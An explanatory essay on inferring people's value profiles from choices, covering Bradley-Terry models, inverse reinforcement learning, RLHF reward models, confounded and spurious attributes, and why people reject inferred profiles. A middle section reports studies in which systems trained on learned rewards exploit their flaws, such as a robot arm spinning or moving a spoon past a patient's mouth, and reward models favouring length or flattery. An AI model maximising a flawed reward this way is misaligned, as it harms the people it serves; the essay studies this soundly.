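# When people reject the values a model infers from their choices

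## How a value profile is inferred from forced choices, and why someone might reject it

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. A program shows a person pairs of options, records which one the person picks each time, and searches for a pattern that would explain the choices. The result is a list of traits with numbers attached, such as a strong preference for saving more lives and a weak one for saving the young. This list, or a description of it in words, is the person's value profile. Companies use the same kind of inference to rank posts, recommend films and train chatbots. People who see their own profile sometimes reject it. The profile may be wrong, or it may accurately describe something the person does not know or does not like.

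Suppose a woman answers thirteen dilemmas about who should live when a self-driving car's brakes fail. The results page then tells her that she prefers to save fit people, and she objects that she never looked at who was fit. Visitors to the Moral Machine, an online survey of this kind, made similar complaints. One of them commented under Boing Boing's *Website asks you to think like a self-driving car and decide* that the site "made a bunch of assumptions about me" and listed the rules they had actually followed. The commenter reasoned that passengers had accepted a risk that pedestrians had not, that the car should stay on course when the numbers are equal, that people come before animals, and that whether somebody is fat or athletic should not matter.

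### What a forced choice records

A forced choice makes a person pick one of two options, with no way to answer "neither", "both equally" or "I cannot decide". The record contains only the two options and the person's pick, without the reason for it.

The journalist who took the survey for Popular Science's *MIT Game Asks Who Driverless Cars Should Kill* faced a pregnant woman in the car on one side and, on the other, a boy, a female doctor, two female athletes and a female executive. The journalist swerved into the barricade, which killed the woman and saved the five. Before a model can learn anything from this, somebody has to turn each option into a list of attributes, meaning properties on which the options differ. One possible coding looks like this:

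| Attribute | Swerve | Stay on course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saved | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Athletes saved | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Children saved | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Pregnant women saved | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Car changes course | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Whoever writes the table decides which explanations are possible, because an attribute missing from it cannot receive a weight. The journalist was unsure about the reasons too. After another dilemma, the journalist wondered whether the choice had saved people for crossing legally or condemned the others for being elderly jaywalkers.

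Designers can make choices easier to interpret by deliberately varying one attribute. In the supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe two dilemmas per session that test preferences about fitness, which they code in three levels: large, neutral and athletic. Both sides have the same number of people, matched by sex. But the traffic signals, who is a passenger or a pedestrian, and which side the car must swerve to hit all vary at random. A visitor whose rule ignores fitness must still save one side, and if the rule is equally likely to favour either side, it will favour the fitter side in both dilemmas one time in four.

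### From choices to weights

The Bradley–Terry model turns a pile of such records into numbers. It gives each attribute a preference weight, written $\theta$, which expresses how strongly that attribute appears to drive the person's choices. An option's score is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. Write $\delta_k$ for the difference between options $a$ and $b$ on attribute $k$. The probability that the person chooses $a$ is then

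$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1\delta_1 + \theta_2\delta_2 + \dots + \theta_K\delta_K)}}$$

The model multiplies the difference between the two options on each attribute by that attribute's weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Attributes on which the two options are equal don't affect the total.

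With weights of 0.5 per person, 0.25 per athlete, 0.5 per child, 1 per pregnant woman and −0.5 for changing course, the total for the dilemma in the table is 1.5. The model therefore gives an 82% chance of swerving.

Fitting the model runs this calculation backwards. A computer starts with the recorded choices and searches for the weights that would have made them most probable. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the weights gave it. A choice with a probability of 82% has a penalty of 0.2, and one with a probability of 18% has a penalty of 1.7, so the search moves away from weights that give low probabilities to the choices the person made.

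The procedure does not look for the reason behind a choice. Weights of 1.25 per athlete and 1 per pregnant woman, with no weight on the number of lives, also give the swerve 82%. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) treat this as a problem of assigning credit, because the options differ in many ways at once and the standard model takes every difference to be an equally plausible cause. For example, if a student picks Brown University over Penn State, any human observer would guess that the student wants small classes or the liberal arts, not a name early in the alphabet. The observer already knows which reasons are plausible, but the fitted model has only the differences between the options. More choices help only if the attributes vary independently in them. Attributes that keep varying together are confounded, and the choices cannot show which one mattered.

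### From weights to a description

When the attributes already have names, the last step, putting the weights into words, is almost mechanical. A positive weight on fitness becomes "you prefer to save fit people". The word "prefer" attributes a motive to the woman, although the weight only summarises how her choices varied with fitness when the other attributes were held fixed.

Often the attributes have no names. If the options are pieces of text, a language model can convert each into several thousand numbers that are individually meaningless to a reader. To get named attributes, Wojtowicz and colleagues have a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions. For moral dilemmas, these include privacy and adherence to tradition. They then find the direction in the space of numbers that corresponds to each dimension,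 so that a weight along it can be interpreted as a statement about the person.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use no weights. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a profile in phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language", and a second model predicts the person's other ratings from that text. On their four largest datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the usable predictive information in the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues still call the profiles guesses, because several different values could support the same ratings and the model that writes the profile may choose one arbitrarily. A profile can therefore predict a person's ratings well and still attribute the wrong value to that person.

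### Behaviour over time, and the training of language models

People also reveal preferences by what they do over minutes or years. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the objective, or reward, that someone is pursuing from how they act. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the economists' notion of revealed preference. The link to forced choices is close. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat every piece of behaviour as a choice from a set. In a comparison the set has two members and the person sees both. When somebody demonstrates a route, the set is every route they could have taken, which nobody writes down. If $r$ is the reward and $C$ the set, the probability of choosing $c$ is

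$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between comparisons and demonstrations with a walker on a small grid that has a rug in the middle and a goal beyond it. Suppose the walker compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one around the rug. This preference is evidence about the rug but not about the goal, since both paths reach it. A demonstration of the same path is more informative, because many of the routes not taken never reach the goal. It is also riskier, because the program has to assume which alternatives the walker was choosing among, and a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward.

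Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on human comparisons, relies on the same inference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers train a model that can follow users' requests. They collect human judgments of which of two replies is better and fit a reward model to them. Then they adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher reward. The reward model is normally a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes the score, and Lambert reports that most preference tuning still works this way, though RLHF is now one of several stages of training. A rater who picks a reply for its accuracy may also be picking the longer and warmer one, in which case the recorded choice is the same as that of a rater who likes warmth.

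### Predicting choices and describing motives

The usual test of a fitted model is its held-out accuracy, the share of a person's choices, left out of the fitting, that it predicts correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a system built to imitate someone does not need the person's true intentions, provided the inferred ones help it imitate. A system meant to understand the person does need them. They add that there can be several reasons for doing the same thing, so some ambiguity will probably survive any amount of observation. (Whether the data could single out one profile, even in unlimited amount, is the question of identifiability.)

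*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) defines an inversion problem as one where the goal is to know a mental state, but the data contain only behaviour, so someone has to infer the state from the behaviour. The paper imagines a "smart" pantry that learns its owner's tastes from what the owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and used to limit the habit by buying small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat more, and orders large bags. The owner wants to get rid of the pantry even though its predictions are very accurate.

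Kleinberg and Mullainathan also compare this inference to sonar. A submarine commander receives only the times at which sounds return, and uses a rule from physics to convert them into distances. For human choices, the rule would have to come from psychology. More data on behaviour improves predictions of behaviour but doesn't reveal that rule. They know of no formal technique that yet combines psychology and machine learning to make the inference.

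Their argument depends partly on defining "preferences" as what people would choose if they deliberated more, though they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, whatever that may mean. Someone who thinks that what people eat is better evidence of their preferences than their resolution to eat less will not accept that a pantry's contents misrepresent what its owner wants. The same disagreement comes up whenever a person rejects a profile that predicts their choices well.

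### Four explanations of a rejection

The woman who, according to the model, prefers to save fit people may be right that fitness played no part. Perhaps she followed the traffic lights, and the fitter group happened to have the green one. This is misattribution: the model gave weight to an attribute that did not drive her choice. Her rejection is then useful evidence, and the remedy is to move the weight to the attribute that did, preferably after showing her dilemmas in which fitness varies but the lights do not.

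The question may instead have given her no way to say that fitness should not count, because the Moral Machine has no button for that. With enough well-mixed dilemmas, a person who ignores fitness will get a weight near zero, which does little harm. But if she habitually breaks ties the same way, she might choose an athlete over a large man nine times in ten when everything else is equal. The model would treat this consistency as a strong preference and assign fitness a weight of about 2.2, although she would have answered "equally" every time if she could. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent public wish to treat lives unequally is a product of this forced-choice format. If so, the question needs to change, because correcting her weight by hand would not prevent the same error in other visitors' profiles.

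She may also be wrong about her own motives, or unwilling to admit them. Another commenter on Boing Boing had followed explicit rules about numbers, species, traffic lights and age. The results page showed all of these rules, but also a marked tendency to save men. The commenter could not tell whether this was "unconscious misogyny, or an artifact of the small sample size", and thirteen dilemmas are too few for anyone to tell. If the tendency is real, deleting it on request makes the profile more agreeable but less accurate. If a person is unaware of her motive, she can instead look at the choices that produced the weight. If she knows her motive but would rather not say, she has a claim to privacy, and Sorensen and colleagues count the exposure of people's underlying values among the risks of their method.

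Finally, she may recognise the tendency but not want a system to act on it, which is the pantry owner's complaint. Kleinberg and Mullainathan report a more realistic case from an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks friends' posts placed those by friends of another race (in the United States) or religion (in India) lower, even after the auditors accounted for how much the content interested the user. When asked, users seemed to value both groups' posts equally. Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the difference to automatic behaviour. The algorithm that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version. This is decent evidence, but some users may have answered questions about race and religion politely rather than accurately, in which case the previous explanation would apply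 to them.

A model that predicts a person's choices can keep the weight for a tendency the person disowns, but a system acting for that person should leave it out of its objective. Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's creators, took this view of the whole survey. "We don't believe [the users' decisions] should be implemented," Knight Science Journalism (2018) quotes him as saying. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, and compare this to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgments and principles until they fit together. Such an edit records which values the person stands by, and need not be a claim about which values drove the original ratings.

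Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish these cases. A misattributed trait still predicts well as long as the confounded attributes vary together, and under each of the other explanations the weight may also predict forced choices well. Dilemmas that vary fitness alone can expose a misattribution, since the woman's choices would then split about evenly. If she still favours fit people, more dilemmas of the same sort would reveal little more. Adding an "equally" button helps, but someone hiding a preference may press it as readily as someone who has none. And if a results page asks only "Is this you?", a person who means "I don't do that" and one who means "I do, and please don't copy it" will both answer "no".

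## How correlated attributes put weight on the wrong trait

A model can put weight on the wrong trait even when a person knowingly follows one rule and breaks it only once, by accident. Suppose a woman must repeatedly choose which of two people to save. She always means to save the younger one and ignores fitness. In ten pairs, the younger person is also fitter, and she picks that person nine times and slips once.

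### One sum, two weights

Write $\theta_Y$ for the preference weight on youth and $\theta_F$ for the weight on fitness. In each of the ten pairs the younger person is ahead by one unit on both attributes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of saving that person as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_Y + \theta_F)}}$$

The two weights enter the formula only as a sum. The probability of nine such picks and one slip is proportional to $P^9(1-P)$, which is highest at $P = 0.9$, and that makes the sum ln 9, or about 2.20. Any two weights with this sum explain the ten choices equally well. They differ only in what they predict for pairs in which the younger person is less fit:

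| Weight on youth | Weight on fitness | Saves the younger person if fitter | Saves the younger person if less fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |

The fitting program still has to report one set of weights. Many programs penalise large weights, which statisticians call regularisation, partly because someone who always follows their own rule would otherwise get an infinite weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant $\lambda/2$. If youth gets the whole 2.20, the squares add up to 4.83. If each attribute gets 1.10, they add up to 2.41, the lowest total possible for two weights that sum to 2.20. A light penalty therefore produces weights of about 1.10 each, and the woman's results page describes her as caring about fitness as much as youth. For two people of the same age,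 the model predicts that she will save the fitter one 75% of the time, though she would have no reason to prefer either.

Adding ten crossed pairs, in which the younger person is the less fit, removes the misattribution without anyone having to ask the woman about her motives. She again means to save the younger person and again slips once. The probability of that choice depends on $\theta_Y - \theta_F$, so nine picks out of ten put the difference between the weights at 2.20 as well. The sum and the difference can both be 2.20 only if $\theta_Y = 2.20$ and $\theta_F = 0$.

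### Which pairs, and how many

More pairs of the original kind would not have achieved this. Suppose she saw 1,000 pairs in which the younger person was fitter, and picked that person 900 times. The standard error of the sum (its statistical uncertainty) would be 0.11 instead of 1.05, but the program would still split the sum evenly, because none of these pairs contains any information about the difference between the weights. Statisticians call attributes that vary together collinear. When attributes are perfectly collinear, their separate weights are not identifiable, and a smaller standard error on the sum only makes the wrong profile look better supported.

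Real surveys seldom confound two attributes perfectly, and even a few crossed pairs, in which the younger person is the less fit, help. But they help less than a balanced design would. If the younger person is fitter in 90 pairs out of 100 and the other ten are crossed, the fitness weight is about as uncertain as it would be after 36 pairs divided evenly between the two types. The penalty makes this worse. With $\lambda = 1$, a woman who saves the younger person in nine out of ten pairs of each type gets a fitness weight of 0.27, because ten crossed pairs are too few to overcome the penalty's pull towards splitting the weight equally between youth and fitness. With equal numbers of each type, her fitness weight would be zero however strong the penalty.

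Small samples also make the estimated weights unreliable. In the balanced set of twenty pairs, the estimated fitness weight is zero, but its standard error is about 0.75, and one more slip in a crossed pair would raise the estimate to 0.41. The Moral Machine varies attributes at random, which separates the effect of traffic lights from that of fitness over many visitors, but attributes can easily line up by chance in one visitor's thirteen dilemmas. A survey can therefore estimate a population's preferences well and still give each person who takes it a poor profile.

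A penalty also works as a prior, an assumption about which weights are plausible before any choices are observed. Using an equal penalty means assuming that youth and fitness are equally likely motives. If a designer penalised fitness ten times as heavily, the woman's inferred weights would be 2.00 for youth and 0.20 for fitness, which is nearly right. But a neighbour who made the same ten picks based only on fitness would get the same weights, and they would be badly wrong. The choice of units also matters. If a designer codes large, neutral and athletic people as 0, 1 and 2, and every pair sets an athletic person against a large one, an equal penalty attributes 80% of the total to fitness. Another common choice, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, does not distinguish between the three rows of the table, because all three incur the same penalty.

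Better priors, such as the named dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, can rule out silly explanations. They help less when both candidate explanations are reasons people really have, such as youth and fitness.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

The error is easy to see and fix with two named attributes, but harder with dozens of attributes and a neural network in place of two weights. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated three robot tasks whose true reward they knew. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

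The study had no human participants, so nobody could misreport a motive. The researchers took a robot that already did the task well, made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, and recorded 324 runs. They paired every run with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and labelled the run with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred. They then trained a neural network to infer a reward from these preferences and a new robot to maximise that reward. For comparison, they trained another robot directly on the true reward.

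| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Tien and colleagues could rule out bad training as the explanation for the new robots' low success rates. In Feeding, the new robot scored 277 under the learned reward and the competent robot scored 124, so the new robot was doing very well by the reward it was trained on. Under the true reward, the new robot scored −27 and the competent robot 129.

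The error in Feeding arose because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is never negative. The network instead learned something close to the signed difference in position, which would count ten centimetres in front of the mouth as −10 and ten centimetres behind it as +10. In front of the mouth, a higher signed difference always means a shorter distance, so the learned reward ranked these runs correctly. But it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

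Deleting irrelevant attributes does not fix this error, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth should count. The woman's profile could go wrong in the same way. If every pair set a pensioner against a thirty-year-old, her choices would not show whether her rule was to save the younger person or the one closer to thirty. The two rules give opposite answers when the choice is between a baby and a thirty-year-old.

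Irrelevant attributes explain the failure in Reacher. The true reward there depends only on the arm's distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the network could also see the arm's joint angles and speeds, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. In the recorded runs, speed correlated slightly with reward, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The robot trained on this learned reward folded its arm and spun so much faster than in any recorded run that the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for missing the target. Removing the distractors one by one improved the robot's performance almost in proportion. The network's accuracy on test pairs improved only a little, because the wrong weight had done little harm on ordinary runs.

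The spinning arm is the more worrying of the two cases for anyone who wants to use a value profile. A small, mistaken weight on fitness is a minor annoyance on a results page. But a system that searches for the highest-scoring option may concentrate on options where that weight matters most, including some unlike any the person has compared.

Tien and colleagues also tried 780 and 7,140 pairs. As the data grew, success in Reacher went from 4% to 5% to 10%, and in Itch Scratching it never got above about 1%. In Feeding it rose from 6% to 44% to 60%, plausibly because some of the random runs carry the spoon past the mouth and a larger set contains more of them. The woman's confounded pairs have no such exceptions, so seeing more of them would not help her. In HalfCheetah, another task, the true reward depends on little besides forward speed, and the reward learned from the largest set ranked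 the competent robot above the robot trained on that learned reward. More comparisons help to the extent that they include cases which separate the candidate attributes. Fifty rounds of adding comparisons with the new robot's own attempts did not fix the rewards, so collecting more data does not guarantee finding those cases.

Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when the attribute that matters is missing. They hid the food's location in a version of Feeding where the learned reward had led to success 97% of the time, and success dropped to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. The network had put extra weight on the remaining attributes, including a joint angle irrelevant to the task. A robot that learned from the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without the food's location, so the missing information was needed only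 for inferring the reward. A value profile has the same weakness whenever nobody recorded the attribute that actually guided a person's choices.

### Spurious attributes in reward models

These simulations are small by current standards, but the problem also occurs in the reward models used for language models. Researchers call an attribute spurious if it correlates with people's choices without causing them. Length is the usual example, because better answers are often longer. Kobalczyk (2025) points out that the features of texts often correlate strongly, and that developers often collect comparisons opportunistically, without deliberately varying length and accuracy independently.

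Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed mathematically how models learn spurious correlations under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), *Selective Tie Learning*, describes two ways a spurious attribute gains weight. Both depend on the differences between the winner's and loser's attributes in each pair (winner minus loser). If the average difference on the spurious attribute is not zero, that attribute predicts the winner directly. If its differences vary together with those of an attribute that does matter, it gains some of that attribute's predictive power, which is called leakage.

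The woman's first ten pairs could put weight on fitness by both routes. The person she picked was fitter by 0.8 units on average, and the difference in fitness always equalled the difference in youth. Adding the ten crossed pairs brings the average difference in fitness to zero, and the difference in fitness no longer varies with the difference in youth.

Both quantities depend on where the comparisons come from, not on how many there are. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own summary of the work, describes neural networks trained on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs and tested on pairs in which the spurious correlations were reversed. Accuracy was about 25% with both the smallest and the largest training sets, below the 50% expected from guessing.

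Those networks learned from artificial data with attributes the researchers had planted. In real comparisons, researchers first have to find the spurious attributes. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without a list of candidates. The method converts each answer into numbers and trains a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the difference between the two answers in a pair from 32 attributes, of which only about four are active at a time. A language model then names the attributes, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant. Across seven collections of human judgments, predictions based on these attributes achieved 67% of an opaque reward model's improvement over guessing.

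Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable from expressed preferences. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the comparisons cannot measure which of these a person prefers. The method for producing the answers largely determines how they differ. For the PRISM collection, designers sampled answers from 21 language models, and these differ mostly in tone, style and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, designers had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, and these differ more in content. Both projects gave people the same instructions, to start conversations about values, but their data could still support quite different profiles.

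One result from Community Alignment looks like a profile that people would reject. Answers that stressed sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Someone reading that weight as a value would conclude that the raters were hostile to environmental concerns, yet 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, so the negative weight probably reflects a dislike of irrelevant advice. This explanation is more plausible than hostility to environmental concerns, although it rests on reading examples, and political leaning is a weak guide to what somebody wants from a travel tip. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability itself might mark down environmental advice even for users who had asked for it.

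The raters' own explanations give the method some support. In 60% of the cases checked, a rater's written reason matched at least one of the attributes active in that pair, compared with 33% for attributes chosen at random from the inactive ones, so a match can easily occur by chance. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their attributes cause anyone's choice. Holding length constant rules out length as the explanation, but traits that nobody measured could still explain the choices.

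They also estimated weights for individual raters, using the crowd's weight as the prior. Most raters preferred lists to paragraphs, though an estimated 18% leaned toward paragraphs. Adjusting this one weight using up to sixteen of a person's conversations improved predictions of that person's other choices by about one point on a standard measure. The prior is sensible when data are scarce, but it gives someone who has made few choices a profile close to everybody else's, so the model may infer that they have a trait because other people have it.

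### Separating causes from correlates

When confounding comes from the comparisons, the obvious remedy is to change them. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious attributes, and choose the winner of each by coin toss. In the woman's case, a tie would be two people of the same age, one fit and one not. Adding ten such ties, with five wins for each side, would give weights of 2.20 and 0, just as the crossed pairs did. The change a tie makes to a weight is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two scores, so a tie has no effect once the model scores both sides equally.

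*Selective Tie Learning* uses this to choose the ties for which the model's scores differ most. In one experiment, a small language model learned to recommend hotels. A good recommendation depended on price, distance and star rating, while seven other attributes, such as the age of the building, were positively correlated with quality in training and negatively correlated with it in the test. With 500 ties chosen this way, the model was right 92% of the time, compared with 75% for 500 random ties. On a second task, where safer answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test, the figures were 68% and 59%.

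The researchers could make these ties because they had decided in advance that the building's age did not matter. With a value profile, whether an attribute matters to the person is what is in dispute. Before adding a tie between a fit person and an unfit one of the same age, somebody has to know that the woman is indifferent between them. If she does care about fitness, the ties will erase that preference.

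In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to correct for spurious attributes without listing them. They ask a language model what makes an answer good, such as being factual, and have it rewrite answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie, because neither answer is useful there. This raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a common test, from 81% to 88%. A Bradley–Terry version improved from 79% to 85%, but did worse than an earlier method of the same general type on the hardest chat questions. Bharadwaj (2026) took a similar approach in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using artificial contrasting examples, but reduced a measure of miscalibration only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

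Rewriting one quality at a time is the textual version of a crossed pair. It suits qualities with a reasonably agreed standard, such as accuracy, since hardly anyone would defend a preference for false answers. But a person may really like long answers or emojis, and a language model that classifies these as superficial overrides that preference. The method therefore corrects rewards for quality better than it would correct profiles of individuals.

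*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to separate its internal representation into two parts, only one of which determines the reward. Training changes the representation until a second component cannot predict people's choices from the other part. This is meant to put length and flattery in the part that doesn't affect the reward. The resulting reward models were more accurate on mathematics and dialogue, and less sensitive to length and flattery.

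That is useful evidence about data in which length and quality sometimes diverge. But the method cannot solve confounding in general, because the training still sorts attributes by how well they predict choices. In the woman's first ten pairs, fitness predicts her choices exactly as well as youth does, so those pairs give no basis for putting one rather than the other in the part of such a model that counts.

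Information from outside the choices has to settle which trait mattered, and one candidate is the person's reason for choosing. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. A standard reward model working from images was right on 83% of new pairs where the larger cube was still red, and on 17% once the colours were swapped. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model had gone by colour alone.

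Hwang and colleagues then added a sentence to each comparison giving the reason for the choice, such as "the cube is larger". They turned the sentence into a direction in the model's embedding space, then trained the model to explain the choice by differences along that direction and to score the two options equally on everything else. This raised accuracy with swapped colours to 71% when the model learned two tasks together, and to 96% with four. Part of the gain with four tasks came from more varied comparisons, since the larger cube was blue in two of the four tasks. Training on all four without reasons raised the standard model's accuracy from 17% to 53%.

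In a version that used the cubes' recorded positions and properties instead of images, the researchers varied the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. The models without their method improved only slightly and soon stopped improving, while theirs reached 91%. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, their method reached 78%, compared with 54% for a standard model given no reasons. The simulator supplied all these reasons, and all of them were true, but people explaining their choices may leave out the real reason or not know it.

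## What the models assume about the person choosing

Even if crossed pairs show that a woman's choices follow youth and not fitness, they don't show that she wants to save the young. To infer a preference from choices, a model needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people usually pick what they prefer and make more mistakes when the preference is slight. But people depart from this in regular ways when they follow habits, overlook things or misjudge what an action will lead to. A model that leaves out these departures can infer the wrong preference even if no two attributes vary together.

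### Wanting and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between preference and behaviour a planner. A planner takes a reward, which represents what the person wants, and returns what the person does in every situation. If the woman saves the younger person every time, at least three combinations of reward and planner fit:

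| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To save the young | Picks the option she prefers |
| To save the old | Always picks the option she likes less |
| Nothing in particular | Saves the younger person out of habit |

No dilemma can distinguish these rows, because they predict the same choice from her every time. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same ambiguity once it includes the reliability parameter $\beta$, which multiplies every weight. A weight of 2.2 with $\beta = 1$ gives the same probabilities as a weight of −2.2 with $\beta = -1$, which would describe someone who reliably picks the worse option. Program designers rule out the second reading only by requiring $\beta$ to be positive.

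Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and produces the behaviour regardless. The proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. A system meant to serve the person also has no safe course, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

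Sensible explanations can conflict in the same way as the silly-looking ones in the last two rows of the table. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has a pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he does have them because he seems so confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice acts sensibly under both. Most observers would decide between the two after watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but only because they assume that she then picks the outcome she wants.

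Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a want from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The "habit" row is hardly longer than that minimum, since it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero, so it is among the simplest explanations. The row in which she wants to save the old needs only two more minus signs than the row in which she wants to save the young, so it is almost as simple.

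They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to record how strong each human bias is. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

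Designers can rule out the reversed reading by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer, and few people would object. The argument therefore does not show that real value profiles are reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting rationally and no amount of observation can establish them. They note that people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Problems arise when the assumptions are open to dispute, as with the owner of the smart pantry, who may want Doritos or merely fail to resist them.

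When the woman says "that isn't me", her statement is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assuming that she knows her motives and reports them honestly. That assumption is modest and may often be right, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality, since people's accounts of their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

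### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Designers usually assume that people are more likely to choose better options. If someone behaves exactly as a model with this assumption predicts, unlimited observation identifies their reward well enough to rank every possible way of behaving. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards produce the same ranking only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first multiplies the whole reward by a positive number. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The third adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving.

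A system that acts for the person can ignore differences between rewards that lead to the same choices, but a description of the person may depend on them. For example, one reward might give points only for arriving home, while another might also add points for each step nearer and subtract points for each step away. Both lead to the same walk, but a profile based on the first would describe somebody who wants to be home, and a profile based on the second would describe somebody who also enjoys getting closer.

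A model that assumes people always do what is best for them learns which option they rank first, but not how the others compare. Someone who always takes the same one of three routes never shows which of the other two they would rather take. If people sometimes choose other options by mistake, and choose the better ones more often, the model can infer the rest of the ranking from their mistakes.

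All this holds only if the assumed planner is right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when it is slightly wrong. The paper measures the error in an inferred reward from 0, where the reward ranks all ways of behaving correctly, to 1, where it ranks them in reverse. In the common models with slips, small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour. For any model with this property, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 1 if real behaviour can differ at all from the predicted behaviour.

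When a person hardly cares about age, a tiny flaw in the model can reverse the preference it infers. A weight of 0.02 on youth gives a 50.5% chance of saving the younger person, and a weight of −0.02 gives 49.5%, so these opposite preferences differ by only one percentage point in behaviour.

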